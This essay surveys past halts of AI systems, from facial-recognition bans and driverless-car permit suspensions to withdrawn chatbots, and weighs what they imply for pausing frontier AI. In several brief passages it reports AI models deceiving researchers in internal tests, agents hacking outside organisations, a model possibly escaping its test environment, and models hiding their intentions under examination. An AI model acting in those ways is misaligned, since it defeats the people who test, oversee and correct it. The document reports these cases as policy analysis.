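# When ethical or safety objections stopped AI systems, and what this shows about pausing frontier AI

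## What counts as a halt, and who can order one

Since the late 2010s, city councils, courts, regulators, customers and developers have stopped some artificial intelligence (AI) systems after people objected that the systems were unjust or dangerous. Cities have barred their police from using facial recognition, police departments have dropped software that forecasts crime, California took away a driverless-car company's permit, and developers have pulled chatbots offline. In 2026 some developers also held back their most capable general-purpose models.

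In a frontier pause, one or more developers deliberately stop training or releasing the most capable AI models for safety reasons. The older cases can help show whether such a pause could work, but only once it is clear what stopped in each case, who ordered it, and how long it lasted. Headlines tend to blur these differences by calling every case a "ban".

### The systems in question

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with a stored set of faces and returns likely matches. Police use it live, when cameras check passers-by against a watchlist, and after the event, when an officer runs a still from a security camera through a database of mugshots. The law often treats these two uses differently. *Article 3* of the Artificial Intelligence Act, the EU's main law on AI, classes live scanning as "real-time" identification. It counts short delays as real time so that police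 cannot avoid the stricter rules by waiting a few seconds. Anything slower is "post-remote" identification.

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crimes are likely to happen or who is likely to be involved. Police use the forecasts to decide where to patrol or whom to watch.

A driverless-car permit is a state's permission to run cars on public roads with nobody at the wheel. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles issues this permit, and a company needs another from the Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers for rides.

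A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation, usually in text. Older ones pick from scripted replies. Most newer ones write their answers using a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. In September 2026, these included OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos. The AI Act's standard also rises as models improve, because a model has "high-impact capabilities" under the Act if it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models on record.

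### The kinds of halt

A halt is any stop to the sale, use or release of an AI system, whoever orders it and however long it lasts. Halts come in several kinds:

- A ban is a halt that a law or rule imposes with no end date. San Francisco has barred its own departments from using facial recognition since July 2019.
- A moratorium is a halt that comes with an end date or a condition for ending it. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, stopped the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, as Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues recount in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024). The agency called this a ban, but the five-year limit makes it a moratorium.
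- A suspension is a regulator's order that takes away permission to operate until the operator meets stated conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023.
- A withdrawal is the removal of a system already in public use. The US National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot, Tessa, after activists showed that it gave harmful advice.
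- A cancellation is a customer's decision to end a contract. The city of Palo Alto dropped its contract with PredPol, a company that sold crime-forecasting software.
- A withheld release is a developer's decision not to release a finished or nearly finished model. OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 after the model tried to deceive researchers in internal tests, according to press reports that Gangwar (2026) summarises in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

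Legal definitions sometimes differ from these. In the AI Act, "withdrawal" means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, while "recall" means getting it back from the organisations that use it, or disabling it there. Under the Act, taking down a chatbot that people already use is therefore closer to a recall.

Two further terms describe how a halt can end. A condition for return is what someone must show or do before a halted system may run again. It can be precise, such as passing a particular test or filing a particular report, or too vague for anyone to tell whether the operator has met it. A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it. Adding one to a ban makes it more like a moratorium, because the ban's supporters must win a second vote to keep it.

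### Who can order a halt, and how far the order reaches

A developer can halt only its own systems, but it has more power over them than anyone else does. It can stop training, selling or releasing a model in every country at once, without first proving anything to a judge. Most of the abandoned systems that Johnson and colleagues studied ended because the organisation that built or used them chose to stop. A developer can reverse that choice just as freely, unless it has bound itself by contract or to a regulator. If it has already published a model's weights (the numbers that make the model run), other people's copies will keep working after it stops.

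A buyer can stop little beyond its own use of a system, and its ban does not keep the vendor from serving other customers. The US Department of Defense bans Mythos, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the department affirmed the ban on 3 September 2026. Losing a contract may also matter little to the vendor. After Palo Alto and other cities stopped using PredPol, public-records requests turned up PredPol contracts with dozens of US cities, many previously undisclosed.

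City councils are in much the same position as buyers, except that they can bind every city department at once and make the rule hard to undo quietly. San Francisco's ordinance, as published by American Legal Publishing, makes it unlawful for any city department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition on city-issued software or devices. The ban has no end date, but it has exceptions, including one for phones and computers with a built-in face-recognition feature that can't be deleted, provided the department doesn't use it. The ban does not cover federally regulated facilities at the airport and port, businesses, or private residents. TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition* adds that police could still use footage from privately owned cameras in their investigations. Companies were also free to keep developing the software, and Fortune (2019)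 reported on the day of the vote that they were doing so.

A state or national legislature can go further, because it can bind private companies as well as its own agencies. The EU, for example, has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) describes the ban, in force since 2 December 2026, as one of several changes to the AI Act. But a legislature has less power to enforce its laws outside its borders, so a company can comply by leaving the market and keep selling everywhere else.

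A licensing regulator is in a stronger position, at least on paper. Where the law requires a permit, the operator has to stop as soon as the regulator revokes it, and the operator usually has to show that it should get the permit back. Nobody has to prove a new violation each time the operator wants to restart. But a permit covers only one territory. After Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, it kept running them in Pittsburgh, as Chappidi and Singh (2026) mention in *To Build or Not to Build*. Most software also needs no permit, so regulators can't stop it this way.

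For general-purpose models in the EU, the European Commission comes closest to this role, although it issues no licences. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it may ask a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law-firm publication. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier raised the possibility of a recall after incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the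 Commission to mention a recall over specific incidents. The formal step that the Commission's AI Office had taken by then was more modest. On 24 August, it sent model providers its first requests for information, which Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A data protection authority enforces privacy law and can order a company to stop processing the data of people in its country. For a chatbot, that may amount to a shutdown there. Italy's authority did this to OpenAI's ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. Such an authority has much less power to act on a complaint that a system is dangerous in ways unrelated to personal data.

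Courts can stop a system that breaks existing law, even if the law wasn't written with algorithms in mind. A Dutch court made the government stop using a system for detecting benefits fraud because it violated the right to privacy in the European Convention on Human Rights. But courts can act only after someone sues, which is slow and expensive. The legal team that challenged Idaho's algorithm for allocating home-care benefits spent 2,000 attorney hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before it won a settlement. Johnson and colleagues found that halts through courts and enforcement agencies took significantly longer than others, often several years. The order may also not apply to the company that built the system. When Arkansas lost a similar case, the state paid the whole settlement, with no contribution from the vendor, interRAI.

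### The four outcomes

The outcome of a halt is often harder to establish than the halt itself. There are four possible outcomes. The halt *lasted* if it is still in force. The system *restarted* if the halt ended after someone met the condition for lifting it. The system was *replaced* if the halt is still in force in name but a similar system does the same work. The halt *lapsed* if it ended without anyone answering the objection.

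The first step in telling them apart is to check whether the order still stands. If it does, the next step is to check how the work gets done now. When a police department gives up its forecasting software, the halt has lasted if officers went back to planning patrols by hand, but the software has been replaced if the department bought a comparable product from another supplier. If the order no longer stands, the test is whether it set a condition for return and whether there is evidence that somebody met it. An expired deadline, a change of government, or a company's announcement that it takes the concern seriously is not such evidence. If the order ended for one of those reasons alone, the halt lapsed, even if the system that came back is better than the old one.

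GPT-6 Astra is a fairly clear example of a restart. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI slowed the model's release to add safety tests after concluding that its hacking abilities might reach the company's "critical" threshold, then released it in September 2026 with the strongest of those abilities open only to a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI both chose the condition and judged whether it had met it, so this restart is weaker evidence that someone answered the objection than one approved by an outside body would be.

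Whether other cases count as halts depends on what "the system" includes. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. This was a lasting halt if the objection was to judging applicants by their faces, but if the objection was to letting an algorithm screen applicants at all, HireVue replaced one objectionable product with another. The sensible rule is to identify the objection that led to the halt and judge the case by it.

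Uber's halt in Tempe was only local, as its cars in Pittsburgh show. This is a separate weakness from replacement, because the Pittsburgh cars did no work in Tempe.

Classifying a case requires six facts: the date, who ordered the halt, the stated reason, the condition for return, what happened next, and the position in late 2026. Several of these are easy to get wrong. San Francisco's supervisors, for example, voted for their ban on 14 May 2019, but it took effect on 1 July. Stated reasons deserve some suspicion. Few of the organisations that Johnson and colleagues looked at explained their decision publicly, and the researchers suspected that pressure from shareholders or financial projections sometimes played a part. Often there was never a condition for return, so a restart in the strict sense is impossible, and the halt either holds or somebody abandons it. The current position needs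 checking every time because journalists usually cover a halt much more heavily than its end.

### Stopping use and stopping development

Nearly all past halts stopped people from using or selling a system but left its developer free to keep building it. Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents, and organisations had stopped 77 of them (85 percent) after deployment. The database leans towards systems that had already caused public trouble, so it misses many projects that companies dropped in private. But laws show the same pattern, which the database's bias does less to explain. Every relevant policy that Johnson and colleagues identified for their cases prohibited the use of a technology but not its development.

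The AI Act follows this pattern by design. It does not cover research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms. This exemption does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, according to the wording that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Under the Commission's guidance on enforcement, a company must also notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models. So the Commission may well learn about a frontier model while it is still in development. But the halts it can request under Article 93 concern a model's availability on the market.

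This hardly mattered for facial recognition. A face-matching program on a developer's own computer identifies nobody on the street, and stopping the police from using it removes most of the harm that people objected to. Frontier models may be different, because they can do damage before release. In October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. Withholding a model from release would not remove this risk either, because the developer can keep running it.

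Halts to development are rare, and developers themselves ordered the recent ones. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing some of its work on Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI said at the time that it would eventually release the model, and it began doing so on 3 September.

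## Three views of what past halts show about pausing frontier AI

People who argue about a frontier pause draw three lessons from past halts. The precedent view is that earlier halts show a frontier pause is feasible. The sceptical view is that those halts are weak evidence because they were local or brief, or because little was lost by stopping. The authority view is that halts last when a body independent of the operator can refuse a restart, so feasibility depends on creating such a body. The main texts behind all three views draw mostly on cloning, nuclear weapons and other older technologies rather than on police software or chatbots, so the AI cases are a fairly new test of these views.

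### The precedent view

The precedent view is mainly a reply to the belief that a technology as valuable as AI will arrive whatever anyone decides. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, stated that belief in *The future of AI is already written*. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects it as total technological determinism and argues that people can still choose which kinds of AI to develop first. Other critics of the belief have quite different worries. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, for example, ties it to authoritarian politics. In the same article, the institute reports that the journalist Karen Hao, the DAIR Institute and two other groups have launched a project to show how widespread the resistance is.

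The fullest version of the reply is older. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If strong incentives made a technology unstoppable, people would have pursued every technology that had strong incentives behind it.
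2. *People have refused or slowed several such technologies because of safety or ethical objections.*
3. Frontier AI does not differ from those technologies in any way that would make refusal impossible.
4. Therefore a frontier pause is feasible.

Evidence could overturn the premise in italics, by showing that the technologies were never worth much or that people dropped them for other reasons.

Grace's list of slowed technologies includes nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. Some of this caution did great harm. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures barely pursue genetic modification of humans, though it might make them more competitive, and they didn't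 need a treaty to hold back. When a scientist in China edited babies' genes, the authorities imprisoned him. Grace also doubts that economic incentives are as strong as people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

A list like this is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because technologies stall for many reasons. Grace acknowledges that nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may not be useful. AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, applies a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects cases where someone could have gained substantial value from a technology but gave it up because it would harm other people. A company that drops a product because bad publicity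 is driving customers away doesn't meet that test.

The legal researcher Matthijs Maas argues instead, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), that people usually undercount restraint because histories barely mention technologies that were never built. When a state gives up a promising weapon, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. By his count, states undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on radiological "death dust". In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines.

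But Maas concedes that the motives were mixed. Cost, political instability and infighting explain many of his cases, while treaties, public pressure or genuine concern about risk seems to explain only a few. Far fewer cases therefore support the italicised premise. He also names features that made restraint easier in the past: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. AI has these features weakly or not at all, which seriously weakens the inference from "people have stopped valuable technologies" to "people can stop this one". In a version of the essay for a web forum, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, he added that he did not yet think restraint was warranted, only that it deserved study.

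Campaigners are more confident. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* cites the Montreal Protocol, under which emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1986. It also cites human cloning, which about 60 countries have fully or partly banned without a binding global treaty, and which nobody has verifiably carried out. The group argues that a ban in the United States alone, or even just in California, would stop the most advanced work because everyone else is far behind. That claim is weaker now because China has closed much of the gap.

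If one country can't do it alone, the question is whether rivals would stop together. Grace disputes the usual assumption that they are in an arms race. In her simplest model, two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Building is then always the better move. But if building is also certain to destroy everything, at a cost of 10 units to each player, nobody has a reason to build. At a 50 percent chance of destruction, each player does best by copying the other. Her payoffs give these results across the whole range:

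| Chance that building destroys everything | Best move if the rival builds | Best move if the rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45 percent | Build | Build |
| 45 to 90 percent | Build | Hold back |
| Above 90 percent | Hold back | Hold back |

Grace says that she made the numbers up, and the result depends heavily on them. She reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. A player who believed that would build regardless under her model, which treats extinction as no worse than losing to the rival. If extinction were ten times worse than losing, the lower threshold would drop from 45 percent to about 8. Across most of the range, a player would then hold back if it could be sure that the other would too.

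Later work on the precedent side has therefore focused on how to check that a pause is being followed. PauseAI points to bottlenecks in the supply of the most advanced AI chips, which it says only Nvidia designs and only the Taiwanese company TSMC can manufacture, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, proposed a "Compute Pause Button", a global system that would cut off the computing power needed to train dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, concluded that enforcement seems possible as long as a training run needs more computing power than about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. If developers actively hid their training runs, inspectors might catch only larger ones.

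The treaty proposals of this period use history more modestly than PauseAI does. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker cites nuclear non-proliferation, the weapons conventions and the Montreal Protocol as partial precedents, but warns against concluding that an AI treaty would be normal or easy. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also borrows from earlier agreements, and its drafters admit they are not well versed in international law.

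### The sceptical view

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, separates the pause that campaigners want from the one they would probably get. The ideal pause would bind every government with some potential to build powerful AI. The realistic one would bind a few Western countries, leave chip research alone and contain loopholes. Set against the record of past halts, the sceptical argument is this:

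1. A halt is easy to keep up when users have a cheap substitute and no rival gains by carrying on.
2. *The halts that lasted all met those conditions.*
3. A frontier pause would meet neither, because nothing else does the work of a frontier model and whoever carries on gains an advantage.
4. Therefore past halts are weak evidence that a frontier pause is feasible.

One clear case of a halt that held while a rival profited from it would disprove the italicised premise. The halt on genetically modifying humans is a candidate, although any advantage from modification would take a generation to appear. Belrose rejects the international ban on chemical weapons as a counterexample because she expects advanced AI to be far more useful to an army than poison gas. She expects the race for the nuclear bomb to be the relevant precedent.

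In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), Muhammad Amir challenges the most careful version of the proposal, a coordinated slowdown among the few developers at the frontier, with agreed risk thresholds and verification. He argues that nuclear arms control is a good model for the rules but a poor one for enforcement, because inspectors can examine a uranium plant but cannot examine an AI model in the same way. He says neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a freeze it could not check. As evidence, he notes that within a year of tighter US controls on advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was producing the kind of chips the controls were meant to block. He adds that when a US government order forced Anthropic to suspend its best models in June 2026, the company said rival systems could already reproduce the flagged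 vulnerability.

Both examples are weaker than he claims. SMIC's chips show that the controls did not stop China, but the controls may still have slowed it down. The June order did stop a frontier model, even if it failed to address the danger.

Amir flatly disagrees with Koopmanschap and Barten about verification, and Amir's position will probably get stronger over time. *The possibility of an indefinite pause* (Barnett, 2023) cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved roughly every nine months. If frontier models followed the same trend, a training run that needs 100,000 H100 chips today would need 10,000 in about two and a half years, and inspectors could start to miss it. The estimate is very uncertain and comes from another branch of AI, but even a much slower trend would make enforcement harder every year.

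The claim that rivals would not join a frontier pause found plenty of support in late 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for a coordinated slowdown. President Trump responded that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the country its edge over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). On 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount." *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as opposing restrictions that hinder development because of "one concern or another".

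Johnson and Gao object for different reasons. In Grace's model, a player who copies its rival would raise Johnson's objection, and a Chinese halt that Americans could verify would in principle answer it. Gao's objection doesn't depend on what the United States does, so even a verifiable American halt would not satisfy him. He is an adviser and does not set policy, but if China's leaders think as he does, better verification won't be enough to secure a pause.

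Some industry leaders think coordination is unnecessary. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, thinks each company already has the incentive to train its models safely, partly because it faces "significant liability" for harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia thinks market forces are enough without new laws. Both men's companies would lose money in a frontier pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI supports what he calls pacing, but says this does not mean stopping.

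Belrose also argues that a realistic pause would make AI more dangerous. She expects illegal laboratories to rent hardware abroad, the least cautious researchers to take jobs in countries that carry on, and safety researchers to have to test their ideas on outdated models. Chips would also keep improving. Their performance for a given price doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, developers coming out of a ten-year pause could buy 16 times as much computing power for the same money. If governments lifted the pause all at once, AI could improve too suddenly for anyone to correct mistakes. This objection is strong against a long pause but fairly weak against a short one, since the same rate gives only about 30 percent more computing power after one year.

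Sceptics also count the benefits that a halt delays. Barnett argues that AI could make people far richer and speed up cures for ageing and disease. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of this even though he wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay would mean a great many more deaths. The usual reply is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that even a small reduction in extinction risk outweighs a very long delay. Barnett objects that Bostrom's reasoning treats people alive today as replaceable.

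These arguments about harms and drawbacks concern whether a frontier pause would be wise, not whether it could happen. Belrose thinks a global pause is unlikely, and she would oppose one even if it were achievable, because enforcing it would take powers that could lead to permanent tyranny. A halt can last even when it leads to many deaths. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted for decades, perhaps because nobody could identify a particular person whom a vaccine would have saved.

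### The authority view

No one author sets out the authority view in full. Its parts come from people who want something like a licence for frontier models, and from critics of government algorithms who would rather see some systems refused outright. Put together, they make this argument:

1. Public anger can start a halt, but anger fades while the operator's reasons for restarting remain.
2. An operator that controls its own restart will therefore tend to restart whether or not anyone has answered the objection.
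3. *Where an independent body can refuse the restart, the halt holds until someone answers the objection.*
4. Therefore the feasibility of a frontier pause depends on creating a body with that power over frontier models.

The italicised premise would be false if regulators gave way as easily as companies do, or if halts lasted just as long without a regulator.

Barnett's survey of past moratoria offers some support, though he wrote it to warn against an indefinite pause. Some moratoria ended quickly, including the voluntary 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 one on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The moratoria that lasted were those that governments wrote into law. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground led to the 1963 treaty, and Germany's three-month halt to nuclear power after the Fukushima accident became part of a complete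 phase-out. But the law may not be why they lasted, since governments may have legislated only where support for a halt was already strong.

The length of a halt can also be misleading. Barnett lists the recombinant DNA moratorium among those that ended quickly, while Grace counts it as a success because the scientists went back to work under guidelines that prohibited certain experiments. In the terms used for AI systems, that research restarted rather than lapsed.

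The most detailed proposal for frontier models is in *Policy on the AI Exponential* by Amodei, whose own company it would regulate. He wants the US government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the other three. If the tests showed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The power would not stop a developer from training a model.

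He wants compulsion because he doubts companies can restrain themselves. Quartz read his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as saying that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on its developers being "willing (or required)" to withhold it at signs of trouble. The authority view relies on developers being required to do so.

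A large developer might help write rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot. Although PauseAI relies on precedent, it also raises this danger, and adds that campaigners must make sure nobody lifts a pause before it is safe to continue.

Proposals differ on how independent the body should be. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, and thinks the industry would probably have to fund it. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, would have competitors review one another's models for a week or two, because they understand the technology and have a reason to keep each other honest. Huamani reports both ideas. Competitors would look for faults, but they might be lenient because they would know that their own models would be reviewed too.

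A regulator would also need to set a condition for restarting that a developer can meet. Barnett doubts that anyone could prove an advanced model safe, since it might hide its intentions even under close examination. If the law demanded proof, he would expect a temporary pause to last for decades. The power to refuse a restart could therefore turn a moratorium into a ban without a vote.

It may be right not to use some systems at all. In *From access and transparency to refusal*, James, Hynes and colleagues (2023) studied how governments use algorithms in welfare and other public services. They argue that making such a system more transparent or inclusive does not settle whether the government should use it at all, and they favour refusal, a collective right to say no. Individual complaints are a poor substitute for that right, as Robodebt and the Idaho lawsuit over home-care benefits both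 suggest. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically claimed back welfare payments, people could contest a debt, but the government kept collecting the money while it considered their appeals.

In practice, the person harmed has to do the work in a lawsuit, while the operator has to do it under a licence. Under a ban, the operator has the even harder task of persuading lawmakers to change the law. James and colleagues warn, however, that companies and governments could undermine refusal too, by offering people a nominal right to opt out and then dismissing their complaints because they could have "just said no".

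### Five questions that divide the views

1. Did objections cause the halts? The precedent view depends on this more than the others do. If organisations mostly dropped systems that worked badly or lost money, their decisions show little about giving up something valuable. Stated reasons may not settle it: Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs abandoned a planned "smart" district in Toronto in 2020 after more than a year of local campaigning, but blamed business conditions in the pandemic.

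2. Do halts outlast the anger behind them? The authority view predicts that they do when someone other than the operator controls the restart, and otherwise tend to lapse. Purely voluntary halts that held for years after the public lost interest would count against it.

3. Does the technology return elsewhere or under another name? Sceptics expect that it usually does. To answer them, a defender of the precedent view needs cases in which the work itself stopped.

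4. Does voluntary restraint survive competition? Zuckerberg and Huang trust each company to set its own safe pace, and Amodei does not. The most telling cases are those in which a developer held back a model while a rival released a comparable one.

5. Does legal power over products extend to frontier models? California could take Cruise's cars off its roads because the cars needed a state permit and ran in a known place. A frontier model can run in a data centre in another country, and its developer can use it without releasing it. If regulators' existing powers don't carry over, a new authority would need control over computing power or training, which no regulator of the older AI systems ever had.

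## Why systems were stopped: objections, poor performance or cost

The precedent view depends on cases in which an organisation gave up a useful AI system because of an ethical or safety objection. Three studies have counted or traced the reasons for halts, and their figures vary widely. In one study, ethical concerns appear in 89 percent of the cases from a public database but only 18 percent of those reported by practitioners, a gap due mostly to the difference in sources.

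### Cancelled government systems

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identifies 61 systems in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand that governments had used, tested or considered for making decisions and then paused or cancelled. The researchers asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents, mostly during 2020. Governments had stopped 31 of the systems after use had begun, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition. Some of these may not have been truly pre-emptive, because police could already have tried the software through outside vendors.

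Doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of the 61 halts, more than any other factor. Civil society criticism or protest contributed to 26, critical reporting to 24, legal action to 19, and officials' own concerns about privacy, fairness or bias to 13. Including rarer factors, the total is 147, or about 2.4 per system. These figures can't show how many systems would have survived without objections. They also can't show how often cost was decisive, because it has no category of its own.

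Some categories are broader than they sound. Nine of the 19 cases of "legal action" are city councils voting for a ban, and the other ten are legal challenges. Protests aren't always about ethics or safety. For example, Boston dropped an algorithm for planning school bus routes after parents complained about disruption, although the algorithm was meant to make pick-up times fairer.

Poor performance was often not enough to stop a system. Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for nearly four years, and Michigan for two years used software that wrongly accused people of benefit fraud, although problems with both were well known. Redden and colleagues attribute the end of the Michigan system to federal pressure and a lawsuit. The errors gave critics grounds to object, but the government acted only under outside pressure. Stopping a system like this probably took both poor performance and objections.

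### How a campaign unfolds

Johnson and colleagues started from campaigns against algorithms, including ones that failed. Of the 40 they studied, 24 had led an organisation to abandon the system. This is not a success rate, because the researchers picked cases for variety and good documentation. They also counted a system as abandoned if just one of its customers had dropped it. The study is more useful for its account of how campaigns unfold, in six phases that can repeat or be missing:

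1. *Discovery*: people learn that the system exists, or that it does harm.
2. *Diagnosis*: critics gather evidence. In Missouri, home-care nurses filled in assessments so that researchers could estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
3. *Dissemination*: critics take their evidence to the press, social media or the street.
4. *Dialogue*: the system's owner responds, sometimes by attacking the critics.
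5. *Decision*: the owner keeps, repairs or abandons the system, or a court or legislature forces it to stop. When outside researchers found flaws in a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients, its maker, Epic, rebuilt it.
6. *Death*: the owner shuts the system down and deals with its past decisions. Most owners left those decisions in place.

Seven factors seemed to affect whether a system was stopped, and how quickly: whether the people it affects use it or are only subject to it, what the owner wants from it, how many other processes depend on it, whether the public knows about it, whether outsiders can test it, how visible the criticism is, and how the law and regulators treat it.

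Consumer products were stopped faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Someone who talks to a chatbot knows it is there and can post its answers online. The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa, for example, was taken down two days after an activist shared screenshots of its advice. Since 2019, an algorithm in Jordan has helped decide which poor families receive cash, and officials have refused to disclose the full list of indicators it uses. It was still running when Johnson and colleagues published their study in 2024, despite a critical report by Human Rights Watch.

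But consumer products also tend to stand alone, so removing one disrupts little else. A government that switches off a benefits algorithm needs another way to decide who gets what. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of public awareness from the effect of how disruptive stopping is.

The reversal of the UK's 2020 exam grades suggests that a government system can be stopped just as fast when the people subject to it know about it. During the pandemic, exam boards used an algorithm to standardise A-level grades, which help to decide university places. Students protested, and a week after the results came out the boards replaced the grades with ones based on teachers' assessments. The students had not chosen the algorithm and could not opt out of it, but they all knew about it, and the boards had a substitute ready. The case is good evidence that protest can stop a system, but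 weaker evidence on whether a halt can last, because the boards had adopted the algorithm for an emergency.

An abandoned technology may reappear elsewhere or under a new name, which Johnson and colleagues call "reincarnation." For example, PredPol became Geolitica a month after Los Angeles police stopped using its software.

### Scandals and quiet failures

Chappidi and Singh drew on two very different sources. They searched the 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", which produced 143 candidates, and kept the 91 in which an organisation had abandoned an AI system. They also surveyed people who build, manage or oversee AI. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that had gone ahead although the respondents thought they should not have. The study's summary table, which differs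 slightly from its text on some of the database counts, gives these figures:

| Factor | Database cases (91) | Survey cases (17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 (89%) | 3 (18%) |
| Feedback or resistance from users, staff, critics and others | 45 (49%) | 8 (47%) |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 (41%) | 1 (6%) |
| Development problems, such as missing data or poor performance | 23 (25%) | 14 (82%) |
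| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 10 (11%) | 9 (53%) |
| Shortage of money, time or expertise | 4 (4%) | 9 (53%) |

The database's bias towards public scandals explains much of the gap on ethical concerns. One company in the survey gave up on a tool for summarising its software engineers' notifications, which no journalist would have written about. Many systems in the survey, unlike most in the database, were also never used, and outsiders have little to object to in software that has not affected anyone.

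Of the 12 systems in the survey that organisations actually abandoned, three (25 percent) involved ethical concerns, compared with 89 percent in the database. If both figures came from the same pool of abandoned systems, a rough calculation suggests that a system with ethical concerns would have to be about 24 times as likely to enter the database as one without them. Such strong selection is plausible, since a tool never released outside its organisation has almost no chance of being included.

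The two sources also rely on different people. Journalists hear from critics but rarely see budgets, while staff see missed deadlines but may not hear from the people a system would harm. Even when an ethical concern is on the public record, it may not be why the system was stopped. Stanford University took its language model Alpaca offline after critics complained that it spread misinformation, but the university's public statement mentioned only the cost of keeping it running. The complaints, the cost or both could have been decisive.

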